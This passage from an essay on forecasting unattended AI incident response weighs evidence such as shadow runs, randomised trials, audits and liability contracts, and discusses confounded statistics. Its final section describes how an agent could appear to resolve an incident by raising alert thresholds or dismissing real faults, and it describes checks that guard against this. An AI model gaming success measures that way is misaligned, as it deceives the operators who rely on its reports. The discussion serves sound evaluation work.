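*P* is the probability before the observation (the prior), *a* is the chance of seeing the observation if the hypothesis is true, and *b* is the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to an early date, meaning a yes to the question about unattended operation in 2028. An audit then finds several ordinary companies where agents already resolved 30% of all incidents in 2027. The forecaster puts the probability of such a finding at 0.6 if the early date is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. The new probability of the early date is (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 67%.

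If the audit looks for such companies and finds none, the same rule applies with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8, and the estimate falls to 25%. A forecaster who would raise the estimate after a good result therefore has to lower it after a bad one. Writing down both probabilities before the result is known helps forecasters resist explaining it away.

Another product launch is weak evidence for an early date, because vendors will keep launching agents whether that date is right or wrong. The probability of a launch might be 0.98 if the date is right and 0.95 if it is wrong, so seeing one would raise the estimate from 40% to only 41%. Demonstrations are also weak evidence. Despite its title, *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026) walks through a simulated incident. Ten launches provide less evidence than ten independent events would, because vendors copy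 each other and often use the same models.

The table ranks six kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest for a forecast of unattended operation in 2028.

| Evidence | For an early date | Against an early date |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Agents pass 90% of new, randomly chosen incidents in 2027, with repairs that last | Scores stay below 70% on new incidents while older tests are saturated |
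| Shadow running | Over hundreds of consecutive incidents, nearly all of the agent's proposals are safe and sufficient | Proposals are often wrong on unfamiliar incidents |
| Random assignment | Agents acting alone cause no more downtime, repeat failures or damage than engineers | Engineers often have to take over the agents' incidents |
| Audited resolution rates | Agents resolve 30% of all incidents at ordinary companies by the end of 2027 | The rate is below 10%, or high only in selected categories |
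| On-call rotas | Companies end night cover for important services and stay as reliable for a year | Companies try this and bring the engineers back |
| Liability contracts | Suppliers agree to pay for all the damage their agents do, at an affordable price | Suppliers cap their liability or exclude actions taken without approval |

The strongest evidence would be many companies ending night cover, but it arrives last, when there is little left to forecast. Random assignment is the best of the six kinds of evidence for the narrower question of what agents can do, because a company can also cut its rota or sign a contract for business reasons.

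### Running an agent in the shadows

Test scores rank lowest as evidence because an agent that passes can still fail in production. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about updates that agents write for themselves, and suggests shadow running as one safeguard for agents that can modify records. In shadow running, the agent receives real alerts and proposes actions, which a program records but does not execute. Engineers handle the incident as usual, and someone later compares the proposals with what worked.

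A shadow run can uncover faults that earlier tests missed. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes one for an automated checker that monitors an AI agent's output, with rules fixed in advance. On its first day, the checker wrongly flagged a repeated star-rating field as made-up filler, an error that would have recurred daily. After a fix, it raised no alarms for 26 days. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, it could still raise a false alarm on up to one day in nine. Because the checker flagged nothing during those 26 days, they also could not show whether it would catch a real fault in production.

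Small companies would learn little from a short trial. *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025) proposes a shadow pilot of two to four weeks for incident agents. At a small company with about one incident a week, that would cover only two to four incidents.

There are few published examples of AI agents investigating incidents. In Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses*, the company's assistant investigated in the background while engineers reverted deployments and restarted clusters. It correctly identified which part of the product was responsible, and Grafana Labs says it found the cause 3.5 times faster. This is one incident, chosen by the company that sells the assistant.

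Meta has much more data, from an agent that only advises. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored the agent's investigations against conclusions that engineers later reviewed. The agent found the exact cause in 45% of scored cases and a useful direction in 60%. It found the exact cause of 55% of infrastructure, hardware and network failures, but only 25% of those caused by experiments on the live product. *Diviner* attributes such gaps partly to data the agent could not get. These scores count against an early date for complex systems, though better access to data could raise them without a better model. The evaluation was also not a true shadow run, because engineers could read the agent's theory while forming their own.

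A company can instead replay old incidents, as Google does every night, but this is less realistic. Datadog, which sells monitoring software and an incident agent, tried rerunning live investigations and found the systems had changed and the data had expired. Meta saves the original responses from its tools and withholds anything engineers learned later. But a replay can't recover data that nobody saved or reproduce delays in the live system.

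Neither method shows what would have happened if the agent had acted. If the agent proposes diverting traffic and the engineer rolls back a deployment instead, the rollback's success does not prove the agent wrong. Someone has to judge the untried action or test it on a copy of the system.

### Assigning incidents at random

A randomised trial avoids this problem by letting the agent act on some incidents. When an alert arrives, a program randomly assigns the incident to either the agent or an engineer. The trial excludes incidents that might require destructive actions. An engineer can take over from the agent at any time, but the incident still counts in the agent's group. Otherwise the agent's hardest cases would be counted in the engineers' group.

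METR used a similar design for programming. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a simulated coin flip decided whether developers could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they could, but this result applies only to the tools of early 2025. In METR's follow-up later that year, returning developers were faster with AI.

There appears to be no published trial that randomly assigns live incidents to either an agent acting alone or a person. The closest published comparison in operations is the one behind Google's 10% reduction in time to mitigation. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it an A/B test, which normally assigns cases at random, but engineers still decided what to do in both groups.

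Comparisons without random assignment tend to report larger gains. At Meta, the median time from detection to mitigation was about two-thirds lower for incidents where engineers used the agent. Ghosh and colleagues also compared incidents grouped by when teams adopted the agent, and found a reduction of 52% for teams that had given it their own procedures and 0–10% for the others. They warn that staffing, the mix of incidents and other differences could explain part of this. Shan and Ratchford's *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team* reports that Datadog's agent cuts resolution time by "up to 95%", which is the best case, not the average. Some of the spread may come from differences between the tools rather than from selection, but a forecaster should give Google's 10% more weight than its size suggests.

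Without a control group, even several months of data can mislead. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) covers 17 weeks and 232 incidents at an Amazon Web Services team with eight on-call engineers, where an agent commented on every ticket. The paper's weekly figures imply that automatic alerts took an average of 8.1 days to resolve in the first four weeks and 1.9 days in the next four. Anyone who stopped there could have credited the agent with cutting resolution time by about three-quarters. The average then rose to 4.7 days in the remaining nine weeks, when a second agent was also suggesting improvements to the team's written procedures. D'Antonio and Xie caution that many outside factors affect these times.

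Incident lengths vary so much that averages are unreliable. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulations at Google to argue that mean recovery times are poorly suited to judging improvements. De Vesine and Luck of Datadog warned in a conference talk that these averages create perverse incentives. In *Measuring Incident Duration*, Benninghoff (2025) thinks abandoning such measures is a mistake and uses simulations to estimate how many incidents are needed to detect a change.

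A trial needs more incidents to detect a smaller effect. Suppose about a third of incidents last less than 0.37 times or more than 2.7 times as long as the typical one. A trial would then need about 66 incidents for an 80% chance of detecting that an agent halves how long incidents last, and about 2,800 to detect a 10% reduction. A company with four incidents a month would need 16 months to detect the halving and nearly 60 years to detect the 10% reduction. Only very large companies, or vendors that pool their customers' incidents, can measure small effects.

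The trial should also fix its main measure in advance. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows that METR's original data support both "19% slower" and "24% more hours", depending on how one summarises them. The choice of measure could matter even more for incidents. If engineers take 30 minutes for each of ten outages, while an agent takes five minutes for nine of them and 1,000 for the tenth, the agent has a much better median but more than three times the total downtime.

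### Audits, rotas and contracts

A company's resolution rate is direct evidence of delegation if an independent auditor checks it. The auditor needs a full list of incidents, including those the agent never attempted. Rootly's *Incident response metrics* recommends excluding duplicates and false alarms and counting a reopened incident once. Two rules from the SRE-Marathon test are also worth copying. Tian and colleagues keep every fault in the total, even if its symptoms disappear before anyone measures them, and never credit the agent when the test itself removes the fault. In production, an auditor would likewise give the agent no credit for an outage that a cloud provider fixed.

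With a random sample of 300 incidents, the auditor could estimate the rate to within about six percentage points. That is precise enough to tell 30% from 10%, though not to compare two similar products.

Changes in on-call rotas are easier to observe but harder to explain. A company can shrink a rota by merging teams or accepting slower responses. Ordinary automation can also reduce the work. *DrP* (2025) describes a platform at Meta that runs investigation procedures automatically. In three scenarios, it reduced the number of steps an on-call engineer had to take by a factor of 4 to 20. An unchanged rota is not strong evidence against agents, since Google wants agents to keep operating costs level while code changes multiply. A rota change would be informative if a company removed night cover entirely from a service its customers depend on, and kept it that way through at least one serious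 failure.

Contracts are useful evidence because a supplier that underestimates how often its agent fails loses money. If a supplier charges $50 an incident and accepts full liability for failures that cost the customer $10,000 each, it loses money when the agent fails more than once in 200 incidents. Its price is therefore evidence of how reliable it believes the agent is. A promise to refund the subscription would be much weaker evidence.

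No supplier appears to have published a contract of this kind. D'Antonio and Xie assume the opposite arrangement, in which humans "will inevitably be held accountable". Exclusions would also matter, because a supplier that refused to pay when a customer had set permissions too broadly could have avoided paying for an accident like the Kiro outage.

### When a figure changes for another reason

A statistic can improve or worsen without any change in what agents can do. This brings the probability of observing the change if the predicted date is right closer to the probability of observing it if the date is wrong, so by Bayes' rule the observation deserves less weight.

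Engineers' average recovery time can rise when agents successfully handle the easy incidents. Suppose a company has 80 easy incidents that take an engineer 20 minutes each and 20 hard ones that take 120 minutes each, for an average of 40 minutes. An agent then handles 70 of the easy ones in five minutes each. The engineers' average rises to about 87 minutes, although none of them has become slower, while the average for all incidents falls to about 30. InfoQ (2026) calls this the Leftover Principle, meaning that automation takes the routine work and leaves people with the unusual and difficult problems. A forecaster therefore has to compare incidents of similar difficulty.

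Comparing the incidents an agent handles with all others can overstate how much the agent helps. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that incidents at Microsoft with a written troubleshooting guide ended sooner than those without. Incidents with a guide are natural candidates for an agent, so the agent would look fast even if it did nothing to shorten them.

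The number of incidents can change too. Google's engineers say AI-generated code creates more opportunities for reliability problems, and the outage in Grafana Labs' parallel run began with an AI-generated database query. If incidents rise from 100 to 200 a year and agents resolve half, engineers still handle 100, so their workload alone would not show that agents had resolved the other 100. The agents' resolution rate can also be misleading, because it rises if the additional incidents are easy.

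An agent's permissions can change while the model stays the same. If Google's engineers used their emergency control to stop agents from acting alone, the share of incidents resolved without approval would fall to zero because of the engineers' caution, even if the agents were as capable as before. Malik's system withdraws permission automatically when failures in one category of incident pass a threshold, so a loss of permission there is better evidence of a problem with the agent. Recording the agent's proposals even when it isn't allowed to execute them would help distinguish changes in caution from changes in ability.

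A silenced alert can also be mistaken for a repair. Google's AI Operator stops when the alert clears, but a separate program checks whether the mitigation succeeded. Without such a check, a system could count an incident as resolved after an agent raised the alert's threshold or dismissed a real fault as a false alarm. Security teams face the same risk when agents sort through alerts that are mostly harmless. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert and has another agent challenge the proposed decision. For operations, an auditor can check whether customers' requests succeeded, using measurements that the agent has no permission to change.
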